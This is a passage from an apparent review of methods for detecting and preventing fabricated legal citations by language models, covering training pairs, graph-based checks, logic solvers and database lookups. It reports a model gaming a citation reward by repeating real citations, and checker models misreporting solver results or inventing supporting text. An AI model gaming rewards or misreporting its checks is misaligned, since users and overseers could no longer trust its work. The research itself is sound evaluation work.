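An answer's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences in gain affect the loss. The loss falls as the model favours the real citation more strongly over the corrupted one.

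Ovcharov made 2,244 pairs from Ukrainian court decisions of 2024, each containing an original and a version with an altered citation. His program replaced the cited article with another from the same code, kept the article number but changed the code, or inserted a nonexistent article number between 9000 and 9999. A fourth type of alteration was supposed to cite laws passed after the decision, but the program ignored dates and picked an article from another code. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model preferred the original in 99.7% of the validation pairs, averaged over three runs.

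Ovcharov himself argues that this figure shows little. Both answers in a pair come from the same template and differ only in one citation, so the model can tell them apart by surface form. In about a quarter of the pairs, the wrong article has an implausibly high number. In about half, the named code does not fit the surrounding text. Accuracy passed 95% within the first 30 of 339 training steps, which is consistent with the model learning such shortcuts. He also did not test whether the trained model writes better citations in its own answers.

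He suggests harder pairs, such as neighbouring articles from the same chapter or provisions already repealed on the date of the decision. For the tenancy Act, a model would learn almost nothing from rejecting "section 9417". A useful pair would contrast version 2 of section 12 with version 1 for a notice given in August.

Rewarding real citations directly can also let a model raise its reward by repeating them. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Chinese law with a reward equal to the share of its statute citations that were real. An answer with one real and one invented citation gets 0.5. If the model gives the real citation nine times, the answer gets 0.9, even though the invented citation is still there.

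The average reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, and the number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46, but the score for applying the right provisions barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. When Hu and colleagues switched the reward off once it stopped helping, the model averaged 4.27 citations per answer and scored 0.681.

### What restriction costs

Lost fluency seems to be the smallest drawback. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that placeholders did little harm to the text. Masks can be more awkward, because a model may begin a sentence that no permitted citation fits. Letting the model reason freely first and restricting only its final choice helps. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Qwen3-8B was most accurate on all four test datasets when it worked this way.

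Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, was the most cautious model that Demir tested. It wrongly picked a holding in 30.1% of the items where none was correct, compared with 37.8% for the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the items that did have a correct answer, whereas every generative model did so on fewer than 8%. Across Demir's test items, Jev therefore made about 130 fewer wrong picks than Gemini but more than 660 additional needless abstentions, or at least five for each wrong pick avoided.

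Demir weighs the two errors with a simple formula:

cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

Here k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check by a person. Nobody has measured k for legal research. For a court filing, where a wrong citation can bring sanctions, k is probably well above five. A tenant without a lawyer might have nobody to check the citation, so a refusal could leave him with no answer.

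Asking a model to be careful is easier than restricting what it can write, but it helps little. When Chen, Yin and Zhou told models to express uncertainty, the models fabricated somewhat less, but their citations were correct no more often.

The most serious drawback for lawyers is that the system blocks arguments the graph's builders did not foresee. Suppose a tenant's lawyer wants to argue that the landlord's notice breaches a consumer protection law that no court has yet applied to tenancies. The graph has no edge between the two laws, so a system that requires a path will reject the argument, however good it is. Bose accepts that a claim may have a basis in law even when his graph has no path to support it.

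Even without a hard restriction on its output, a system that works only from past decisions tends to report the law instead of arguing about it. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) produced commentaries on the German Civil Code from 4,555 court rulings. An expert rated the best version 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, structure and logical order, but the commentaries lacked the "committed arguments" that practitioners expect.

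A designer can avoid much of this problem by restricting only the citations and figures and leaving the argument unrestricted. The lawyer could then cite the real text of both laws and argue for a connection that nobody has recorded.

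## Comparing an answer with its source documents and with formal rules

A program can check a model's finished answer even when the system does not restrict the model's arguments. It can compare the names, numbers and relations in the answer with the supplied documents, or test the answer against rules written in formal logic. Unlike a lookup in an outside database, these checks can catch a wrong party or deadline in an answer whose citations are all real.

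### Counting names and numbers

The simplest method is to count matches. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, applied two such measures to summaries of court judgments:

entity precision = named entities in the summary that also occur in the judgment ÷ all named entities in the summary

number precision = numbers in the summary that also occur in the judgment ÷ all numbers in the summary

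On 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments, GPT-4 Turbo's precision ranged from 0.905 to 0.942 for named entities (people, organisations, places, statutes and similar) and from 0.966 to 0.986 for numbers, depending on the prompt. Legal-LED, a smaller summariser trained on US litigation documents, scored 0.719 for entities and 0.819 for numbers. These models are long out of date, but their errors show what kinds of mistake these measures can detect. In one ChatGPT summary, a magistrate convicts the appellant under section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, a section the judgment never mentions. Legal-LED assigned another Indian case to a "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana".

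Other errors can go undetected. One summary of a UK judgment gave a sum as 4.5 million instead of $2.5 million, and Deroy and colleagues think the model took the 4.5 from "Clause 4.5". A program that compares only digits would accept the figure, because 4.5 occurs in the judgment. Another summary left out the name of an important Act. Neither measure penalises this, because both check only what the summary contains. Neither checks who did what, either. If a landlord's letter gives notice to the tenant and the summary says the tenant gave notice to the landlord, every name and number can still match.

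### Comparing graphs

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, added relations to the comparison. Their program builds three small knowledge graphs, one from the source documents, one from the user's question and one from the model's answer. Standard software finds the entities, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the relations as triples. The program then calculates two shares:

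Entity Grounding = entities in the answer that match one in the source or question ÷ all entities in the answer

Relation Preservation = relations in the answer that match one in the source or question ÷ all relations in the answer

Two entities match if they have the same type and the same text after the program has standardised the wording. Two relations match if they connect the same entities and have compatible labels. A weighted sum combines the two shares:

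Composite Fidelity Index = α × Entity Grounding + (1 − α) × Relation Preservation

The team chose the weight α by testing different values, and it was typically about 0.7. If the answer contains no relations, the program uses Entity Grounding alone.

Suppose the source documents are the current section 12 of the Tenancy Act and the landlord's letter to the tenant. With a weight of 0.7, two faulty answers would score as follows:

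| | Invented case | Swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Under section 12, a landlord must give a tenant 60 days' notice, as *Marsh v Dunn* confirms" | "Under section 12 of the Act, a tenant must give a landlord 60 days' notice" |
| Entities found | 4 of 5 (*Marsh v Dunn* is missing) | 5 of 5 |
| Supported relations | Landlord → gives notice to → tenant; section 12 → requires notice of → 60 days | Section 12 → is part of → the Act; section 12 → requires notice of → 60 days |
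| Unsupported relation | *Marsh v Dunn* → confirms → section 12 | Tenant → gives notice to → landlord |
| Index | 0.7 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.76 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.90 |

The answer with swapped roles gets the law backwards, yet it scores higher than the answer that states the law correctly and adds a fake case. It would score 0.70 even if none of its relations matched, so a system that flags only answers scoring below 0.70 would never flag an answer whose entities are all present, however wrong its relations.

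Long answers cause a similar problem, because one invented case among 40 entities lowers Entity Grounding only to 0.975. Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose, in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations*, list how to score answers that mix true and false claims as an open problem. For legal work, HalluGraph's list of unmatched items is probably more useful than its score, because a reviewer who sees "missing entity: *Marsh v Dunn*" knows what to check even when the score is high.

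Counting the question as a source also allows an invented case to count as grounded. If the tenant asks, "Does *Marsh v Dunn* help me?", the case enters the question's graph, and an answer that treats it as real gets credit for a grounded entity. The program also can't check whether the source is current.

### How HalluGraph performed

Noël and colleagues tested the method on 1,100 synthetic question-answer pairs, half about 25 commercial leases and half about 25 appeal court opinions. They made a corrupted version of each correct answer, mostly by replacing an entity, such as changing "Westfield Properties LLC" to "Parkview Realty Inc." Other corrupted answers contained contradictions, such as sums that did not add up.

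They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| Test | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Court cases | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

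An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another, and BERTScore measures similarity using embeddings. BERTScore did little better than chance, since replacing one company's name with another barely changes the overall meaning of a sentence. The entailment model nearly matched HalluGraph on contracts without using a graph, so the evidence that graphs help comes mainly from the court opinions.

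Adding Relation Preservation to Entity Grounding raised the AUC only from 0.87 to 0.89. Relation Preservation alone reached 0.65. On leases with convoluted clauses, the AUC fell from 0.94 to about 0.85 because the extraction step missed entities, which lowered the scores of correct answers.

The method did much worse on short texts. On TruthfulQA, a general test whose texts here averaged 85 words and about six entities, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. More than 70% of the items produced empty or nearly empty graphs. A statutory provision like section 12 may be a single sentence, so comparing an answer with that provision alone would give the method very little text to use.

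AUC also doesn't show how many correct answers a working system would wrongly flag, which depends on the threshold. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for any threshold.

### Are swapped names a fair test?

HalluGraph checks for entities that are missing from the source, and most of the test errors consisted of inserting such entities. For example, "Parkview Realty Inc." does not occur in the lease, so inserting it lowers Entity Grounding almost automatically. A harder test would swap two names that both occur in the lease, such as the landlord's and the guarantor's. Entity Grounding would then stay at 1, and detection would depend on the much weaker relation score.

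Errors that language models make can be harder to detect than artificial ones. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested detectors that use embeddings and entailment, set to catch about 95% of errors. When the errors were answers swapped between questions, the main detector wrongly flagged none of the correct answers. On three collections with errors written by language models, it wrongly flagged 50%, 88% and 100% of the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge on the last collection, wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the errors.

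Sinha suggests that graph methods might do better but did not test them. The kinds of error in the collections give mixed support for this. In a sample of 30 errors by GPT-3, 73% were invented facts, such as awards or dates, which an entity check could catch. In a sample of 30 by the later ChatGPT, 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences, such as attributing a claim to the wrong person. Many of these contain no name or number that is absent from the source, so an entity check could miss them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports the same limit for a detector aimed at invented names, dates and citations.

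Artificial errors can still be useful for training detectors. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes detectors trained only on artificial errors in reviews of scientific papers. In 1,161 real reviews, the best detector found all 20 errors that people had identified. But it had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, wrongly flagging roughly 250 reviews, so about 12 out of every 13 warnings were wrong. This is evidence that a detector can transfer from artificial errors to real ones, but it doesn't show that HalluGraph does.

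### What the guarantee covers

The HalluGraph paper gives a "theoretical guarantee" that both scores equal 1 if the answer's whole graph fits inside the combined graph of the source and question, with the same labels. The paper concludes that such an answer is "provably grounded".

The mathematics is right, but it follows almost directly from the definitions and applies only to the graphs. It would extend to the text only if the extraction step preserved everything that matters in both the source and the answer. A simple extractor might store section 15 of the Tenancy Act as "landlord → may give notice of → 14 days" and lose the condition about unpaid rent. If the model then tells a tenant who owes nothing that 14 days is enough, the answer's graph fits the source's graph perfectly even though the answer is wrong.

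Extraction systems can also mishandle negation. *KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which leading systems did so in up to 40% of cases. If an extractor drops the "not" from "section 12 does not apply", the graph states the opposite of the law. The same mistake in the graph built from the answer can make a false statement match a true one.

Exceptions are hard even for strong models. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could turn 2,290 legal and policy provisions into trees that show which clause overrides which. When a provision contained an exception, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered the words that trigger it only 55% to 64% of the time. They also struggled to attach clauses to the right place in the tree. GPT-5.2's F1 on this task was 0.22 without exceptions, 0.18 with one exception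 and 0.07 when an exception had its own exception. Newer models may do better, but HalluGraph's extractor is far smaller than any of these three.

One remedy is to extract conditions separately. *KGCaRe* (2026) describes a system that extracts triples from a text, then uses a second prompt to find only conditions, exceptions and alternatives. A third prompt derives further triples from those already found, which can introduce new errors. In the paper's example, a guardian needs the parents' consent, and the parents can delegate consent to the Court of Protection. The system infers that the guardian can delegate consent to the court, which does not follow.

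Another remedy is to store several participants in one relation. *HyperRAG* (2026) argues that two-part relations cannot fully represent a fact with several participants. Suppose a graph links "landlord" separately to "60 days", "14 days" and "two months' arrears". An answer that pairs the arrears with 60 days can still match this graph, because the graph doesn't record which items belong together. A separate node for each notice duty would keep that duty's items together, but HalluGraph compares ordinary triples.

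### Testing an explanation with a logic solver

A logic solver can handle conditions directly. The usual kind for legal rules is an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of statements, which may include arithmetic, can all be true together. It returns SAT if they can and UNSAT if they can't. Unlike the program in SOLAR, which worked out the tax owed, the solver here tests an existing answer.

The tenancy answer would give the solver three statements:

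- Rule from section 12: if the landlord gives notice on or after 1 July 2025, the minimum length is 60 days.
- Fact: the landlord gave notice on 10 August 2025.
- Claim in the answer: the minimum length is 30 days.

They cannot all be true, so the solver returns UNSAT. It can also list a set of conflicting statements, called an unsatisfiable core, which would point to section 12.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a system for CalFresh, California's food benefit. When a county grants, refuses or stops someone's benefits, it sends them an explanation. The system checks whether the stated reason is compatible with the regulations and the decision. An UNSAT result means that the justification fails, but it does not establish that the person was entitled to a different decision.

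The program splits the CalFresh regulations into provisions and extracts terms such as "gross income" and "household". It organises these terms in an ontology whose structure comes from LKIF Core. OpenAI's o1 model then translates each provision into a formal rule, which the program stores with a citation. For each case, the program retrieves the relevant rules, translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary and adds the facts.

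In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The rule and facts were:

if gross income > limit for the household's size, then not eligible

gross income = $728.11 in wages + $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit = $2,678.41

limit = $2,082.00

The solver returned SAT. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same explanation, it returned UNSAT and identified the regulation on gross income.

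They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, ten for each of five topics, testing each case with its real decision and with the opposite one. They report an overall accuracy of 0.977, with all the errors in cases about student status, where accuracy was 0.90. The solver was less precise in identifying the provision involved, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The paper says the core consistently included the expected provision. If it always did, an F1 of 0.51 means about two-thirds of the provisions listed for income were wrong.

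Reversed decisions, like HalluGraph's swapped names, are an easy test. In the San Diego case, the explanation includes the rule that excess income makes a person ineligible. That rule and the income figures contradict "eligible" even without the regulation. High accuracy on such cases is therefore weak evidence that the formal rules represent the law correctly. A harder test would include explanations that use an outdated limit or omit an exemption.

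The San Diego case illustrates the risk. According to the hearing decision, the gross income test does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member, but the formal rule has no such exception. If a county wrongly refused one of these households for having too much gross income, the solver would accept the explanation under this rule. The decision also gives two limits for a household of one, $1,354 ordinarily and $2,082 for people in a wider eligibility category, but the rule sets the limit by household size alone. The man's income exceeded both limits, so neither gap affected his result.

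### Consistency is weaker than support

SAT means only that the solver found no contradiction. If the tenancy answer said "60 days" and cited *Marsh v Dunn*, the solver would return SAT, because no rule mentions that case. A consistency check can therefore catch claims that contradict the law but not unsupported additions, which include most foreign facts.

A stricter test checks whether the claim must be true given the rules and facts. The program gives the solver the rules, the facts and the negation of the claim. If these cannot all be true together, the claim passes. "The minimum is 60 days" passes this test, but "*Marsh v Dunn* confirms this" does not.

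Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied this stricter standard to clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. For each pair of statements, a system had to determine whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models either judged the text directly or translated it into logic. After the translation, the researchers had the model classify the result and also ran Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Accuracy on 610 examples was:

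| Model | Direct judgment | Model classifies the logic | Z3 classifies the logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%, so the solver was useful with only two of the five models. The problem was the translations the solver received. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that when Z3 reports a contradiction in ordinary linear arithmetic, the formulas really do contradict each other. The contract itself may not contain a contradiction, because some translations included obligations that appear nowhere in the clause. Even after three attempts at repair, 28.7% of Llama's translations were unusable, compared with none of Claude's.

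The middle column should also be read with caution, because the models often reported a result that the solver did not give when the researchers ran it, even though the prompt told the models to run the solver. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, including cases where Qwen's code was invalid. A system should therefore run the solver itself and use its output directly.

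Strict logic also rejects inferences that lawyers would accept, so a checker that applies it would flag many sound legal answers. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset, they moved 71 from "follows" to "neither" because the conclusion needed an unstated assumption. In one example, a clause covered information disclosed in any form. Under the strict standard, it did not follow that the clause covered spoken information, because that conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that speech is a form of disclosure.

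### Checking the translation

The solver takes the formal rules as given, so somebody has to check them. A program can confirm that a rule runs, but *Law And Order* (2026) warns that a rule that runs may still differ from the one in the legal text. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes further checks for rules that contradict each other, have no effect or apply too broadly. Like SHACL checks on a graph, these checks would probably miss a single wrong number.

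In a round-trip check, a model translates a statute into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, there was an error in at least one of the translations. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applied this method to Texas statutes, whose vocabulary of nearly 200 logical terms makes checking by hand impractical. The method cannot detect an error that affects both logical versions in the same way. For example, if the first translation leaves out an exception, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions will agree.

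The Texas project also translated each rule separately, so it could lose connections between provisions, such as the one between section 12 and its exception in section 15. The paper suggests translating connected provisions together, which requires a graph that records the connections.

Wang and colleagues propose leaving the remaining gaps to lawyers. When a claim neither follows from the rules nor contradicts them, the solver can look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it. For example, if a landlord gave notice by text message, the program could show the lawyer that the answer depends on the single assumption that a text message counts as writing.

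## Looking up citations in databases that are incomplete

A logic solver cannot detect that *Marsh v Dunn*, the case cited in the tenancy answer, is invented. That requires searching for the case in a collection of real decisions. Programs can do this quickly and catch most invented cases, but most collections are missing some decisions, so a real case can look invented too.

### From a citation to the page it names

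Suppose the answer cites "Marsh v Dunn, 41 Ten Rep 212, 218", which means page 218 of a case that starts on page 212 of volume 41 of the Tenancy Reports. Both the case and the series are invented. The program first extracts the citation from the text and normalises it, for example by changing "Ten Rep" to the standard abbreviation. It then queries the database for the volume, series and first page. If it finds a case there, it compares that case's name with "Marsh v Dunn". Finally, a person or a model reads page 218 to see whether it supports the claim about notice.

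The most widely used free service for the first three steps belongs to Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener. To build it, Free Law Project (2024) analysed more than 50 million citations in American case law and listed every known series of reports with its variant names. The service can therefore correct "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations remain ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and two of these have a case at that place. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists the possible results:

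| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Found | CourtListener has a case with this citation |
| Several matches | The citation fits more than one case |
| Not found | The citation has a valid form, but CourtListener has no match |
| Unknown reporter | The text looks like a citation, but no such series is on the list ("33 Umbrella 422") |

The service returns the matching case, and the user's own program has to compare the names. That comparison would have exposed *Varghese*, the fake decision in *Mata v. Avianca* whose citation belonged to another case. But a comparison that is too strict rejects real cases. LawNext (2025) tested CiteCheck AI, a citation checker that LawDroid built on CourtListener. It caught every invented case in the *Mata* filing and the fakes that the reviewer had added to one of his own old briefs. However, it also marked a real case, *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't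 of Justice*, as invalid. CourtListener writes out "United States Department of Justice", which made the two names only 71.7% similar, below the program's 80% threshold. Expanding common abbreviations before the comparison would avoid this error.

Newer free tools also try to check whether a cited case supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced Mellea-LRC, an open-source program by two master's students, on 30 October. The program extracts the case citations from a document, then checks whether each is authentic and whether it supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates. It takes about eight minutes per document. Another free, open-source checker is cite.review. Its creator, Chang, notes in *FAQ* that many similar products are paid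 and closed-source.

Free Law Project's service and CiteCheck AI look up only cases, so neither would check the tenancy answer's reference to section 12.

### A test with five kinds of error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well language models carry out the whole process on 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from US federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The team planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are older models' statements of what a real case decided, which the team checked by hand against Westlaw, a commercial legal database.

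The team tested the models on 390 of these texts. Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own searches and reading the results. It had up to 30 steps to look up citations and read opinions on CourtListener and to search the web. The team also ran most of the models without these tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, had similar tools and a similar step limit.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
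|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without tools | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with tools had the highest recall, but about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Gemini found more errors with tools than without, but its F1 fell because it also raised many more false alarms. About three in four of Claude Code's warnings were correct, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

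The type of error made a large difference to recall:

| Error | How the team made it | GPT-5 with tools | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Made up the series, volume and page | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Took the name or the reference from another real case | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | Changed it to an earlier page of the same case | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
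| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content | Changed what the case stands for, or used an older model's false summary | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The scores for nonexistent citations overstate how well the lookup catches fabricated citations. The team used series of reports that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a list of real series is enough to reject these citations. Fabrications like *Varghese* name a real series and are harder to catch. The wrong case names are a fairer test of the lookup, and GPT-5 and Gemini found all of those too.

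Thorough checking takes many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per text, although half the texts contained two citations or fewer. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations, so checking a whole brief this way could be slow and expensive.

### Why models miss wrong pages

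A wrong page reference is a minor fault if the case supports the point elsewhere. But a reader who finds no support on the cited page must read the whole opinion to tell whether the citation gives the wrong page or misrepresents the case.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to limited access to the text and page numbers of opinions. Page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis, and 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Limited access is probably only part of the explanation, because models also fail to notice that a cited page is wrong when they are given the page.

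Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a paragraph from a court opinion or a brief together with the text of the page it cited. In some examples, Verma had replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. In others, only the page number was wrong. Models almost always noticed the wrong case, with recall between 93% and 100%. The results for wrong pages were much worse, even for fairly recent models:

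| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Valid citations flagged, opinions | Valid citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

One opinion quotes "statements must be analyzed in context" from an earlier case. Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a sentence that does not appear on the page. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 similarly claimed that the point was "expressly" or "explicitly" on the page. A checker that makes up evidence introduces a new falsehood, which a busy lawyer may well believe.

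An ordinary text search could catch some of these errors without a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. However, a text search would also flag genuine quotations that contain an ellipsis, a bracketed change or a scanning error.

Verma also told the models to look for the quoted words and to require support on the page itself. This helped every model, but all of them also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the instruction makes models more likely to flag any citation, not better at telling good citations from bad ones. That conclusion seems too harsh for Claude Opus 4.6, which, on court opinions, caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the valid citations.

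The true figures may be somewhat better than these results suggest. When three legal analysts labelled a sample, they agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the pages counted as wrong may support the point.

### Real citations that the database lacks

Liu and colleagues found 27,949 different citations in the briefs they collected. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of these were Westlaw or LexisNexis numbers, such as "2006 WL 644442", which commercial publishers assign to decisions in their own databases. CourtListener may hold the same decision without listing its Westlaw number.

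An incomplete database causes many false alarms if a program treats every missing citation as fabricated. Suppose the database lacks about a tenth of real cases, and a brief contains 100 real citations and one invented one. The lookup will fail for the invented citation and about ten real ones, so about ten of the eleven warnings will be wrong.

The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 flagged about 11%. The better systems kept searching after the first failure. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. For "2006 WL 644442", it found a document from another federal case on a government website that cited the same decision by the same number. Claude Code often searched for the decision itself, which can establish that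 the case exists but not that the Westlaw number belongs to it.

Finding a citation in a second document is now weaker evidence that the citation is real. Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and a fake in one of them could seem to confirm the same fake elsewhere. A judge's opinion from before 2022 is much safer for confirming a citation.

Judges are careful about concluding that a case does not exist, even with better access to cases than these programs have. In one decision in Charlotin's database, a court looked for *Hogan v. Allstate Insurance Co.* by its Westlaw number and found nothing. It then searched the federal courts' filing system for any case between parties with those names before writing that "as far as the Court can tell, this case does not exist". Judge Amit Mehta in Washington made two similar searches for another case. He called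 it "seemingly nonexistent" and gave the lawyer ten days to explain, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

### The same answers scored against two graphs

Researchers also look up citations to measure how often models invent them, and gaps in the database can badly distort the result. Ovcharov, who built training pairs from Ukrainian court decisions, showed this by scoring the same answers twice.

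He put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four commercial models, which gave 400 answers. A program extracted every citation to an article of one of 16 legal codes or the Constitution. It then looked for each article in a citation graph built from the country's register of court decisions. The score, which he calls citation grounding, is simple:

citation grounding of an answer = cited articles found in the graph ÷ all cited articles

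Ovcharov had two versions of the graph. The sparse one, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. The dense one, which he derived from the same register about ten weeks later, held 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The answers, the extraction program and the score stayed the same. One minus the score is the apparent rate of fabrication:

| Model | Score, sparse graph | Score, dense graph | Apparent fabrication, sparse | Apparent fabrication, dense |
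|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.855 | 0.997 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 0.823 | 0.998 | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.822 | 0.999 | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.791 | 0.989 | 20.9% | 1.1% |

The range therefore fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, although the answers did not change. The models made 1,654 citations in total, of which the sparse graph lacked 386 and the dense graph lacked 4.

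Nova Pro scored 0.46 on family law with the sparse graph and 1.00 with the dense graph, because the sparse graph included few citations to the Family Code. In the sparse results, models appeared to cite family and labour law badly and criminal law well. This pattern looked convincing because a lawyer could easily think of reasons for it.

Ovcharov also tested a fifth system, a legal assistant that uses RAG, and compared the articles it cited with a separate register of legislation. The sparse graph had flagged 54 different articles in the assistant's answers, and all 54 were real. One answer about customs violations cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which cover that subject, but the graph contained none of them. In the first version of his paper, Ovcharov took the 54 false alarms as a sign that the method was cautious and would rarely miss a fabrication. He now rejects that reading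 because warnings that are always wrong contain no information about fabrication, and his data could not show how many fabrications the method missed.

He excluded this fifth system from the comparison because it searches the same court decisions he used to build the graph. It scored highest on the sparse graph, but that is expected of a system that can only find decisions in that collection. Many vendors could make the mistake of testing a legal assistant against its own database.

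### Why the graph could not rank the models

The ranking of the four models also changed between the graphs. Haiku came first on the sparse graph and Nova Pro on the dense one. Ovcharov used bootstrapping to test whether either ranking was meaningful. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates each model's average. It does this 5,000 times. If the gap between two models often disappears or reverses, it may be due to the particular questions he asked.

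Ovcharov found no reliable difference between the models in any of the six pairs, at any graph size he tested. On the sparse graph, the differences in score mostly reflected which articles the graph contained, while on the dense graph all the models scored too close to 1 to be told apart. He concludes that no level of coverage makes the score both valid and able to rank models.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the models. He accepts that more questions might reveal small differences, and larger ones would show up with fewer questions. A dense graph could easily distinguish Claude Fable 5.1 from GLM 5.3 Flash, which invented far more of its citations in the test of Thai statutes described earlier. His study does establish that a score from a sparse graph is close to meaningless. He asks researchers to publish the graph's size and collection date with every score. A routine update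 has since overwritten his own sparse graph.

### Which provisions disappear first

A partial graph does not lose provisions evenly. Suppose the complete register contains *k* citations to a certain article, and a partial copy includes each citation with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the copy misses a particular citation is 1 − *p*. The chance that it misses all *k* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The article appears in the graph if at least one citation survives, so:

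chance that the article appears = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Ovcharov's sparse graph had about 467,000 of 331 million records, which makes *p* about 0.0014. For an article that courts have cited three times, the chance is 1 − 0.9986³, or 0.4%. The same calculation for other articles gives:

| Citations in the full register | Chance of appearing in the sparse graph |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | 50% |
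| 1,000 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 98.5% |

An incomplete database is more likely to include frequently cited articles than rarely cited ones, so a model that cites famous articles will look accurate, and one that finds an obscure but relevant article will look as if it had made it up. Collecting more decisions adds obscure articles slowly. To have a 95% chance of including an article with 1,000 citations, the database needs only about 0.3% of the records, but it needs about 63% for an article with three citations.

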